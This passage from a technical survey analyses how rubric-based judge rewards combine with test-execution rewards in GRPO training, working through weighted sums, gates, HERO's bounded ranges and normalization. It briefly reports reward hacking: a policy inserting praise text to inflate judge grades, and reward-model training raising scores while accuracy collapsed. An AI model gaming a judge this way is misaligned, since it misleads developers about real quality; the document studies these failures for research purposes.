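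The exact weights seem to matter less than one might expect. In a separate comparison, Gunjal and colleagues got 37.2% on HealthBench with full rubrics, 38.8% without the importance labels, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, compared one fixed set of weights with weights that the judge chose for each task. The fixed set scored 0.1 to 3.0 points better on safety.

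Separate grades have another possible advantage, which is that their errors can partly cancel. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if each grade has independent noise with variance $s^2$, the noise in the weighted average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise in } r) = \frac{s^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

For the download rubric, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 81/23, so its four criteria reduce the noise about as much as 3.5 equally weighted criteria would. But if the judge misreads the patch or favors confident comments, all four grades may be wrong in the same direction, and averaging them does not help.

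Averaging scores across criteria seems to help only modestly in practice. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash compared successful and failed attempts at command-line tasks. It scored the successful attempt higher 75.2% to 76.4% of the time using any one of three criteria, and 78.3% of the time when the scores for all three were averaged.

### Yes, no or something in between

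With yes/no grades, the generic-error patch gets no credit for the second criterion, even though it stops at the limit. Half credit would raise its reward from 0.67 to 0.83. Adding a middle grade also increases the number of possible rewards under this rubric from 10 to 19, which makes ties less likely.

Judges are less reliable on middle grades, though. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared model judges with human graders on long research reports. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (an average of per-grade accuracy scores), was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes/no grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with three grades. Some of that drop is automatic, because three options leave more room to disagree than two. But *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) found that strong judges disagreed most, both with one another and with human experts, over what counted as "partially satisfied". The project therefore converted three-way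 grades to yes/no before training.

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, argues for keeping at least three grades. Cole treats a yes/no grade as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. Training can move hidden scores toward or away from the cutoff without changing any grades. A middle grade adds a second cutoff, which exposes some of this movement. All 14 such shifts that Cole constructed, using a judge with seven criteria, were invisible with two grades and visible with three.

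This argument is about what developers can detect, and Cole did not test whether three grades train a better policy. If a change in style raises every grade in the same pattern as a real improvement would, developers cannot tell the two apart from the grades alone, however fine the scale. For training, the choice depends on whether a finer ranking is worth using grades on which judges often disagree, and the evidence so far doesn't settle that.

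Kwok and colleagues get finer scores without asking the judge to write finer grades. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it outputs one. An ordinary judge reports only the score it outputs, while their method averages over all of them:

$$R = \sum_g p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g).$$

Here $p(v_g)$ is the probability of score token $v_g$, and $\phi(v_g)$ is its numerical value. If a judge puts 60% on a score of 4 and 40% on 5, the usual method gives 4, but the probability-weighted average is 4.4. The full method also averages over criteria and repeated evaluations. On pairs of command-line attempts, the ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score 26.7% of the time, while the continuous score produced no ties.

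Fewer ties do not mean that the judge is right every time. In one example, two agents sped up a slow database query, but only one properly checked that the results stayed the same. Kwok and colleagues scored the pair 100 times:

| Score | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Incorrect attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single grade, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average over grades, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
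| Average over grades, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The continuous score contains much more information, but it gets the order wrong 23 to 31 times, while the single grade never did. If these two attempts formed a training group, a tie would produce no update. The continuous score would usually push the policy in the right direction, but sometimes in the wrong one.

The benefit in training varied. When Kwok and colleagues added a score of this kind to the usual correctness reward for mathematics, the policy needed about 10% fewer steps to reach the same accuracy. On a simulated robot task, training with the ordinary reward took about 1.8 times as many steps as training with the denser one.

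Continuous scores can also make equally weighted criteria count unequally in the reward. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes judges that return the probability that an answer meets each criterion. Suppose such a judge gives 0.95 or 0.05 on one criterion, depending on whether the answer meets it, but 0.65 or 0.45 on another. Meeting the first then adds 0.90 to the total before weighting, and meeting the second adds 0.20. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that this imbalance can occur even when the judge correctly separates good answers from bad ones on every criterion.

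### Criteria that must hold together

A weighted average lets easy points make up for a serious failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using a weighted average of the grades as the reward. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then kept the wording of the training criteria and changed only how they combined the grades. Giving credit for a group of criteria only when the answer met all of them recovered a third of the loss. Giving one overall score for the whole list recovered nearly 40%, which fits the advantage Gunjal and colleagues found for a single rating.

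With yes/no grades, the grouped reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{j \in I_k} c_j}{\sum_k W_k},$$

where $I_k$ is a group of criteria and $W_k$ is their total weight. The product is 1 only if every grade in the group is 1.

A stricter rule, from *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), sets the whole reward to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly satisfies two or more. The same download patch can therefore earn very different rewards:

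| Rule | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, yes/no grades | (3 + 0 + 2 + 1)/9 | 0.67 |
| Half credit for the second criterion | (3 + 1.5 + 2 + 1)/9 | 0.83 |
| First two criteria must hold together | (0 + 2 + 1)/9 | 0.33 |
| Second criterion is essential, yes/no grades | 0 × 0.67 | 0 |

Strict rules protect against a policy that collects easy points, but they can also remove the differences in score that the rubric was meant to provide. If every patch in a group raises the wrong error, making the correct error an essential criterion gives them all zero, just as the tests do. On tasks where success is rare, there is a case for letting high scores on some criteria partly offset low scores on others early in training.

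### Spreading one judgment over an answer

GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage, including the tokens that had nothing to do with the grade. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, divide the reward among the tokens instead. When the judge decides that an answer meets a criterion, they calculate how strongly each token influenced that decision:

$$b_t = g_t^\top e_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{b_s/\tau}}, \qquad r_t = \alpha_t\, r.$$

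The vector $e_t$ represents token $t$ inside the judge, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the judge's verdict with respect to that vector. Their product, $b_t$, estimates the token's influence on the verdict. The shares $\alpha_t$ add up to 1, and $\tau$ controls how strongly they concentrate on a few tokens. A token's advantage depends on the rewards from that token to the end of the answer.

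On HealthBench, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.5 with this method and 39.5 with ordinary GRPO, while an 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.1 and 47.8. The method reached the level of ordinary GRPO in 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer training steps. The training judge was only a frozen copy of the starting policy, and a larger model graded the tests, so the gain does not come only from learning what the training judge scores highly.

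The method finds the words that swayed the judge, whether or not they deserved to. There is also an oddity in the formula. If all the weights are positive, the sum of remaining rewards can only shrink as an answer goes on, but Zhang and colleagues compare it with an average over all positions. The last tokens of even the best answer will therefore tend to get a negative advantage. And an answer that meets no criteria has no reward to divide, so the method cannot rescue a group in which every rubric reward is zero. (Long agent tasks raise the further problem of dividing credit among actions.)

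### How much signal a rubric adds

The query-rewriting experiment by Bansal and colleagues gives a direct count of how often rewards differ within a group. Experts first graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned those explanations into four criteria: keeping the meaning, naming the key entities, being specific and being well formed. A judge graded each from 0 to 2. The final reward was

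$$R = a\,R_{\text{retrieval}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{rubric}},$$

where $R_{\text{retrieval}}$ is an automatic measure of how many useful passages the search found and how high they ranked, reduced if the rewrite dropped important words or was badly formed. They tried rubric shares of 15%, 30% and 45%. To count the groups with differing rewards, they scored eight rewrites per question from the untrained model, using the same search results for every reward. They then trained a model with each reward and tested it on about 9,000 questions.

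| Reward | Groups with differing rewards | Answer found in top three results |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | n/a | 71.9% |
| Binary | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded retrieval measure alone | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Retrieval measure with 15% rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

Almost all of the extra variance came from the automatic measure, and the rubric added only about three points to it. The jump from 6.5% to 44% is therefore weak evidence of how much signal a judge provides by itself. Bansal and colleagues did not train on the rubric alone.

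The rubric seems to have mattered more for the direction of training. The retrieval measure gave a signal to six times as many groups as the binary reward did, but the resulting model did no better than leaving the query unchanged. Adding the rubric gained two points. The results for all three rubric shares were within 0.4 points of one another, which makes it less likely that the gain came from a lucky run. Two judges not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher. The headline gain of 6 points is relative to the binary reward, which had made the search worse.

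A short calculation shows why variance is not enough. Let $q_i$ be the true quality of attempt $i$, on whatever scale matters for learning. Then, with GRPO's advantages,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i q_i = \rho\,\sigma_q,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and true quality within the group, and $\sigma_q$ is the spread of true quality. The left side measures how strongly the update favours better attempts. Some variance is necessary, since equal rewards produce no update, but the amount drops out because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A judge that assigned random numbers would produce differing rewards in practically every group, with an average correlation of zero. A judge that ranked attempts exactly backwards would produce just as much variance as a perfect one and train the policy in the wrong direction. Partial credit for passing tests ran into a milder version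 of this problem, when differing scores produced updates that mostly cancelled.

The execution rewards in an all-fail group don't indicate which kind of judge is grading it. If the judge's ranking was useful, that can show up in the test results only once the policy begins to pass.

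## Merging the two signals into one reward: sums, gates and bounded ranges

Once a policy begins to pass occasionally, its two rewards can rank its rollouts differently. In a group of four rollouts, for example, only A might pass the tests. The judge gives A a rubric reward of 0.5, perhaps because the code is clumsy and skips a minor requirement, and gives B, C and D 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The developer has to decide how much B's higher rubric reward counts against A's pass.

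Either signal could be wrong. A may have passed by luck, and B may be a correct program that an overly strict test rejected. Most methods give the tests priority, but they differ in how strictly they enforce it and in whether the model can still learn from the reward when A fails too.

### Weighted sums

The simplest rule gives the rubric reward $q$ a weight $w$ and the execution reward $e$ the rest:

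$$R = (1-w)\,e + w\,q.$$

A then gets $1 - 0.5w$ and B gets $0.9w$, so B overtakes A once $w$ exceeds about 0.71. In general, a failure with rubric reward $q_f$ overtakes a pass with rubric reward $q_p$ when

$$w > \frac{1}{1 + q_f - q_p}.$$

The gap between two rubric rewards can't exceed 1, so a rubric weight below 0.5 keeps every pass ahead of every failure.

A failure doesn't have to overtake a pass to be reinforced, though. It only has to beat the group's average, which B does once $w$ exceeds about 0.42. The table shows each rollout's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets:

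| Rubric weight | A (pass, 0.5) | B (fail, 0.9) | C (fail, 0.6) | D (fail, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 (1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |
| 30% | 0.85 (1.68) | 0.27 (−0.23) | 0.18 (−0.53) | 0.06 (−0.92) |
| 50% | 0.75 (1.48) | 0.45 (0.21) | 0.30 (−0.42) | 0.10 (−1.26) |
| 90% | 0.55 (0.13) | 0.81 (1.29) | 0.54 (0.09) | 0.18 (−1.52) |

At 30%, the update still favours only A, but it pushes the policy away from D harder than from B. At 90%, it pushes the policy toward B almost ten times as hard as toward A, the only program that works.

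If A had also failed, every reward would be $w$ times the rubric reward. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would be 1.40 for B, 0.20 for C, −0.20 for A and −1.40 for D at any weight above zero. The choice of weight therefore affects only groups that contain a pass.

A weight is also meaningful only if the two signals have comparable scales. If a judge scores nearly every attempt between 0.6 and 0.8, its rubric reward has less influence than the weight suggests. A learned reward model whose scores vary by ten points within a group has far more influence. The weight made little difference for Bansal and colleagues, but both parts of their sum were graded measures, so neither was a pass/fail result that the rubric could outweigh.

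### A nine-to-one mix

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a technical report from the Qwen Team, describes a reward that relies heavily on the rubric. The reward trains models that simulate the computer environments in which agents work. Given a session's history and an agent's next action, the model predicts what the terminal, website or phone would show. A judge grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, and the rubric reward is the sum of the five grades, from 5 to 25. For some of the training data, a program also checks the prediction and awards 25 for a pass or 0 for a failure.

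The team combines the rubric and the check at a ratio of 9:1, but does not make clear whether the ratio weights two scores for the same prediction or describes the mix of training examples. The matching scales suggest a weighted sum. However, the team says it reserves the binary signal for the subset of the data that has a checking program, which would fit a mix of examples.

The two readings lead to different training. If the ratio sets the weights in a sum, passing the check adds 2.5 points, while one extra point on any of the five grades adds 0.9. A wrong prediction would therefore outrank a right one if its grades totaled three points more. If the ratio describes the data, about nine examples in ten have no check. The rest have only a pass/fail reward, so groups in which every attempt fails still provide no training signal.

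The check's main purpose was to limit reward hacking. During training, the policy learned to insert praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, which raised its grades without making the simulation more accurate. The team also told the judge to require exact matches for predictable content and hid the policy's reasoning from it. The team did not test these measures separately or compare 9:1 with other ratios.

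*Qwen-AgentWorld* also tried two other rewards. For the first, a judge decided whether the new prediction or one from the starting model was closer to the real output. Training converged slowly with this yes/no signal. The second was based on whether the prediction could have come from a real environment, and training barely converged. The paper reports stable training with the combined reward, which supports using graded scores for open-ended predictions but isn't evidence for the ratio.

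### Gates and vetoes

A gate allows the rubric to count only when the tests pass. The simplest version multiplies the rewards:

$$R = e \cdot q.$$

A gets 0.5, and B, C and D all get 0. A response that fails the tests gets 0 however highly the judge scores it. But if A fails too, all four rewards are 0 and the group provides no training signal, just as with the tests alone.

The rubric has no effect in the original group either. With one non-zero reward, GRPO gives A an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, whether A's rubric reward is 0.5 or 0.9. The grades matter only when a group contains at least two passes. If B had passed as well, the rewards would be 0.5, 0.9, 0 and 0, and the advantages 0.40, 1.46, −0.93 and −0.93. A gate can therefore improve the solutions of a policy that already succeeds, but it can't help one that rarely does. It can also do harm if the judge wrongly gives a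 lone pass a rubric reward of 0, because the group then loses its only non-zero reward.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, use a gate that works in the opposite direction, so that the judge can cancel the reward for a correct answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, using 50,248 examples with about seven criteria each. The reward is an equal blend of a 0-or-1 score for the final answer and the weighted share of criteria met:

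$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}}.$$

Some criteria describe pitfalls, such as a common misreading of the image. If the judge confirms that an answer makes one of these mistakes, the answer loses all credit from both halves of the reward.

In the four-rollout group, equal weights give A 0.75 and B 0.45. If a veto cuts A's reward to 0, A's advantage falls from 1.48 to −1.22, and B's rises from 0.21 to 1.36. The veto is reasonable if A misread the picture and reached the right answer only because a second mistake cancelled the first. It is harmful if the judge is wrong, because the update then pushes the policy away from its only good attempt. The judge in *V-Rubrics* receives the answer and the text of each criterion but not the image, so a mistake in a pitfall's wording can directly cause a false veto.

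They compared the blend with training on final answers alone. On four tests of general and academic image understanding, the starting model averaged 64.9, answer-only training 66.3 and the blend 67.7. A more elaborate version scored 68.0. It standardizes each criterion separately and credits only the part of the answer up to the sentence that supports the judge's decision. On seven tests of visual mathematics, charts and logic, that version led answer-only training by only 0.6 points, 62.5 to 61.9.

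These runs differed in batching as well as in reward. The answer-only run processed 480 examples at a time and split them into smaller updates, while the rubric run used 192 examples per update. Tian and colleagues disclose this, but the difference makes it hard to attribute a gain of one or two points to the rubric.

Many of their training examples are very hard. The starting model had failed all eight trial attempts on 36% of the set, so answer-only training would initially get little signal from those examples. Results are not broken down by difficulty, so it is unclear whether the rubric helped where success was rare. The answer score is also only partly comparable to an execution reward, because a language model decides whether the final answer matches the reference.

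### Bounded ranges

Tao and colleagues designed a rule that ranks failures without letting any of them outscore a pass. Their method, HERO (short for Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), combines a rule-based checker for mathematics answers with a learned reward model. It first splits a group into passes and failures. It then rescales the reward model's scores $s$ separately within each part, a step they call stratified normalization:

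$$
\hat r =
\begin{cases}
-\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the rollout fails,}\\[2ex]
(1-\beta) + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the rollout passes.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among rollouts with the same pass/fail outcome as the one being rewarded. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Failures receive rewards between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and passes receive rewards between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$.

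Applying the formula to the rubric rewards of the four rollouts, with $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, gives:

| Rollout | Position within its part | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (pass, 0.5) | Only pass | 0.95 | 1.73 |
| B (fail, 0.9) | Highest failure | 0.05 | −0.46 |
| C (fail, 0.6) | (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.57 | 0.007 | −0.56 |
| D (fail, 0.2) | Lowest failure | −0.05 | −0.70 |

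When only one response passes, it always gets the bottom of the passing range, because its score is both the minimum and the maximum. That barely matters here, because A has the same advantage as with the tests alone, and the failures now differ slightly. If A failed too, the four rewards would be 0.05, 0.007, −0.007 and −0.05, and the advantages would be the same as those from a weighted sum.

Passes always score higher than failures if $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1. The definition allows each value to be as high as 1, so this ordering isn't guaranteed, but Tao and colleagues chose values small enough to preserve it. Even then, a failure can get a positive advantage in a group that contains a pass. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1 and one of sixteen rollouts passes. If the failures average zero, the group's average reward is about 0.056. A failure with a reward close to 0.1 is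 above that average, so the update makes it more likely.

When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, HERO is really a kind of weighted sum. If $u$ is a score's position within its part, from 0 to 1, then (ignoring $\epsilon$)

$$\hat r = e + \alpha(2u - 1).$$

Unlike an ordinary sum, HERO's method limits the scale of the reward model's raw scores, which have no fixed bounds, and ignores how those scores compare passes with failures. A rubric reward already lies between 0 and 1, so an ordinary sum with a small rubric weight would put passes and failures in the same order as HERO, while also preserving the size of the differences between rubric scores. HERO gives the best and worst failures rewards of 0.05 and −0.05 whether the judge scored them 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.51 and 0.50.

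The ranges also preserve the checker's mistakes. A correct answer that the checker rejects gets a reward of at most 0.05, and if its group contains a pass, its advantage is usually negative. Tao and colleagues present HERO partly as a remedy for such rejections, but in mixed groups it only reduces their effect.

### HERO in training

Tao and colleagues took their training problems from OpenMathReasoning, a large mathematics collection. They generated solutions to about 40,000 problems and ran a rule-based checker on the answers. Their "easy-to-verify" set has 2,000 problems sampled from those whose answers passed, their "hard-to-verify" set has 2,000 sampled from those whose answers failed, and a mixed set has 1,000 of each kind. The checker can't distinguish a correct answer in an unusual format from a wrong answer, so the hard-to-verify set may also contain problems that were hard to solve.

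The main policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, was first trained on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, which stopped it from mixing languages and producing irrelevant text. It was then trained with GRPO in groups of eight. The researchers compared HERO with its two components, the mathematics reward model AceMath-7B-RM and the rule-based checker.

The evaluation used four tests with easily checked answers and two with answers that were harder to check, for which GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 48.2% on the first four tests and 47.1% on the other two.

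| Training problems | Tests | Reward model alone | Checker alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

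HERO had the best average in every row. The results from hard-to-verify training are the most relevant to the problem of rare success, because the checker rarely accepts anything and in many groups every response fails. Training with the checker alone left the model slightly worse on the easily checked tests than it was before training. HERO did much better than the checker alone, but beat the reward model alone by only 1.7 to 2.8 points. This small margin is plausible because HERO relies only on the reward model's ranking when every response in a group fails.

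Results from a second policy, OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, strengthen the case for combining the signals. After training on hard-to-verify problems, the policy scored 41.0 on the easily checked tests with HERO, 35.4 with the reward model and 34.6 with the checker. On the other two tests, it scored 34.6 with HERO, 30.9 with the reward model and 27.8 with the checker. HERO again had the highest average in every comparison across the three training sets.

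These results call for some caution. For Qwen, the reward model's scores after hard-to-verify training and after mixed training are identical to the first decimal place on all four easily checked tests. Two different training sets are unlikely to produce that, so one row may be a copying error. The easily checked scores are averages over eight sampling seeds, but no repeated training runs are reported. Single evaluations can also be noisy. In the training curves, the same starting model scores 69.2% on MATH500 in one run and 72.8% in the other, before any reinforcement learning.

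The final scores for training with the reward model alone may also hide HERO's main benefit. In a separate experiment on hard-to-verify problems, such training raised the average reward-model score above 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% to below 20%. Yet the main comparison lists 79.6% on MATH500 for this method, presumably from a checkpoint before the collapse. If HERO prevents the collapse, its benefit is much larger than a two-point gain. But Tao and colleagues show HERO's training curve only for easy-to-verify problems, where training with the reward model alone was also stable.

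### What mattered within HERO

The researchers also tested versions of the method with parts removed or changed, training Qwen on the easy-to-verify set. The right-hand column shows results on HardVerify-Math, one of the two tests with answers that are hard to verify.

| Version | Easy-to-verify tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| No grading within passes or failures | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Grades passes only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
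| Grades failures only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Full HERO, range 0.05 | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| Range 0.1 | 60.3 | 69.8 |
| Range 0.2 | 59.4 | 68.6 |
| No reweighting of problems | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| 72-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | 71.4 |
| Weighted sum, best of three weights | 58.7 | 61.4 |

Grading failures helped more than grading passes on both measures. This is the most relevant finding for hard tasks, where there are few passes to grade. The evidence for it is only moderate, though. HardVerify-Math has 250 problems and each model answered them once, so the 3.2-point difference amounts to eight problems.

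The best range depended on the training data. On the mixed set, a range of 0.1 gave 58.8 on the easy-to-verify tests, compared with 56.4 for 0.05 and 58.1 for 0.2. The main results use 0.05 for easy-to-verify training and 0.1 for mixed training, the ranges that scored better on those same tests. With 0.05 on the mixed set, HERO would have led the checker alone by only 0.3 points. Developers who can't tune the range can expect smaller gains.

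HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. If $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of those scores for one problem and $\bar\sigma$ is its running average, the weight is

$$
\lambda = \lambda_{\min} + \frac{\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma_u - \bar\sigma)}}.
$$

In the reported runs, the weight could range from 0.4 to 3, with $k = 6$, and adding it raised the scores by 1.2 and 3.8 points. But as written, the method multiplies every reward in a group by the same weight, which GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel. The weight can have its intended effect only if the trainer applies it after computing the advantages or leaves out the division. The description's term "advantage reweighting" suggests that the trainer applies it after computing the advantages, but the formula applies it to the reward.

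Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times larger made little difference. Scores rose by 0.8 points on the easily checked tests and fell by 1.8 on HardVerify-Math. Either the smaller model was already good enough to rank these answers, or the larger one was no better at its task in HERO.

The comparison with weighted sums is less decisive than it looks. Giving the checker 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight produced scores of 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9 on the easily checked tests. Tao and colleagues say that such blending destabilizes training, but the final scores are close to those of the checker alone, which is better evidence that blending doesn't help than that it destabilizes training. The stated weights may also be misleading, because Tao and colleagues don't mention rescaling the reward model's scores before adding them. If the reward model scored two answers ten points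 apart, a 10% weight would still leave a difference of one point, more than the 0.9 for passing the checker. The experiment doesn't include a fairer rival to HERO, a sum that gives a small weight to a reward-model score already limited to between 0 and 1.

A better pass/fail judge is another alternative. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replaced the rule-based checker and supplied the only reward, the policy scored 63.3 on the two hard-to-verify tests after mixed training, close to HERO's 64.1. The gap was larger after easy-to-verify training, with 62.5 for the policy and 66.3 for HERO. Part of HERO's advantage over the checker could therefore come from the checker failing to recognize correct answers, and a more flexible pass/fail judge can fix some of those errors without grading failed answers.

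Tao and colleagues acknowledge that HERO depends on a reasonably accurate checker, needs tuning and takes extra computation to run two graders. When they tested whether their reward model could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, it ranked a random pass above a random failure from the same group about 79% of the time on average. However, HERO uses the reward model only to rank right answers against other right answers and wrong answers against other wrong ones, and the test does not measure either.

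HERO's experiments all use mathematics problems and a learned reward model. They are good evidence that a graded signal can help when it can't override the checker, but they don't test how well rubric grades would work in place of the reward model's scores.

### What each rule guarantees

Keeping passes above failures is a weaker guarantee than it may seem. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a stronger one for a particular form of added reward. A developer assigns each state of a task a number $\Phi$, called its potential, such as an estimate of how close the work is to completion. Each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the bonus

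$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Adding this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, however bad the estimates are.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting, when $\gamma = 1$. Over a whole attempt, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

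Every attempt at a task starts from the same state, and the developer sets the potential of every finished attempt to zero, so the total bonus is the same for every attempt. Suppose a judge rates B's unfinished work at 0, then 0.4, then 0.9. B receives bonuses of 0.4 and 0.5 along the way and −0.9 when it finishes, which add up to zero, as D's do.

A rubric bonus on the finished attempt generally doesn't have this form. It adds $0.9w$ to B's total and $0.2w$ to D's, and that difference is exactly what makes it useful in an all-fail group. A potential-based bonus would add the same amount to every rollout's total, so it would vanish when GRPO subtracted the group mean. With one reward per rollout, a developer can't both rank finished failures and keep the theorem's guarantee. (Methods that assign credit to individual steps can still use potentials.)

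| Rule | Every pass outscores every failure? | Distinguishes finished failures? | Best policy always unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Only with a rubric weight below 50% | Yes | No |
| Product | Yes, unless a pass has a rubric reward of 0 | No | No |
| Bounded ranges | Yes, if $\alpha + \beta < 1$ | Yes | No |
| Potential-based bonus | Yes | No | Yes |

The product can change which policy is best because a higher rubric reward can make up for a lower pass rate. An approach that passes 90% of the time with a rubric reward of 0.5 earns 0.45 on average, less than the 0.54 earned by one that passes only 60% of the time with a rubric reward of 0.9.

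With bounded ranges, the trouble comes when passes are rare. Imagine a risky approach to a hard task that passes with probability $p$ and otherwise produces the worst-graded failure, and a safe approach that never passes but always produces the best-graded one. If a pass earns 0.95 and failures range from −0.05 to 0.05, the risky approach earns more on average only when

$$0.95p - 0.05(1-p) > 0.05,$$

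which means that it must pass more than 10% of the time. With a 30% rubric weight and rubric rewards of 0.2 for the risky approach and 0.9 for the safe one, it would have to pass more than 30% of the time.

A range of 0.01 would lower the threshold to 2% in this calculation. A narrower range helps less in actual GRPO training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group without a pass, the grades therefore have the same effect however narrow their range is. If the approaches behind the well-graded failures never lead to a pass, training can abandon the one approach that sometimes works, even though every pass it produced scored higher than every failure.

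## Normalizing the two signals separately

In the four-rollout example, the rubric rewards for A, B, C and D are 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. When every rollout fails, B's GRPO advantage is 1.4 whether the rubric makes up half of the reward or a hundredth of it. Limiting the rubric's share of the reward therefore doesn't limit its influence on training. GDPO and PAPO normalize each signal separately and then add the results. Both were designed for other problems, and neither fully solves this one.

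### How a small reward becomes a large advantage

The cancellation is exact, apart from the small constant in the denominator. If every reward in a group changes from $r_i$ to $a r_i + b$, with $a > 0$, the mean becomes $a\mu + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

*ViRA* (2026), a paper on agents that zoom into very large images, proves this and works out an extreme case in which all $N$ rollouts answer correctly, but one receives a tiny penalty for an extra zoom. That rollout's advantage is $-\sqrt{N-1}$, however small the penalty. In a group of eight, that is −2.65, the same as for a lone wrong answer among seven right ones.

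The leave-one-out method doesn't divide, so the rubric's weight survives. If that weight is $w$, no advantage in an all-fail group can exceed $w$ in size. The table compares B's advantage when every rollout fails with A's advantage when A is the only pass:

| Rubric weight | GRPO: B, all fail | GRPO: A, only pass | Leave-one-out: B, all fail | Leave-one-out: A, only pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.40 | 1.48 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
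| 10% | 1.40 | 1.73 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 1.40 | 1.73 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

The difference matters most when success is rare. At a 1% success rate, about 12 groups of eight fail completely for every one that contains a pass. Under GRPO, all 12 push the policy at full strength toward whatever the judge prefers. (Leave-one-out protects less if nearly every group fails for a long time, because optimizers such as Adam scale their steps to the recent size of the gradients.)

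*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found this amplification in real training runs. Its experiments added a small reward for prediction at each step of an agent's work and varied the coefficient over a tenfold range. Advantages reached about 7 to 9 at every setting, with no trend, and training collapsed every time, with final scores of 0% or 1%. The advantages could grow this large because the trainer standardized many steps together, and the largest possible advantage increases with the number of values standardized together. Standardization cancels a rubric's weight in the same way, although the extra reward in these experiments was not a rubric.

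But amplification doesn't always ruin training. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained recommendation models with a reward based on the share of people who had named the recommended item. Dividing by each group's standard deviation could give a hit on an item named by one person in 40 the same advantage as a hit on an item named by all 40. One run diverged after about 850 steps. Another, with a different model and a length control, trained normally, and the division even helped. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation also avoided the divergence, because it preserves differences in scale between groups.

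*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that a multiplier for each task, such as HERO's difficulty weight, also cancels if the trainer applies it to the rewards. If Tao and colleagues' code followed their published formula, the weight had essentially no effect, and the gains they attribute to it are just variation between runs.

Removing the division would hurt training on hard tasks, because the division also amplifies rare passes. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. Dividing by the standard deviation raised the very easiest and hardest problems' share of the training gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with 6,000 problems, GRPO improved the success rate on the hardest ones, while training without the division stalled. It would be better to keep the division for the execution reward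 without letting it inflate the rubric signal.

### GDPO

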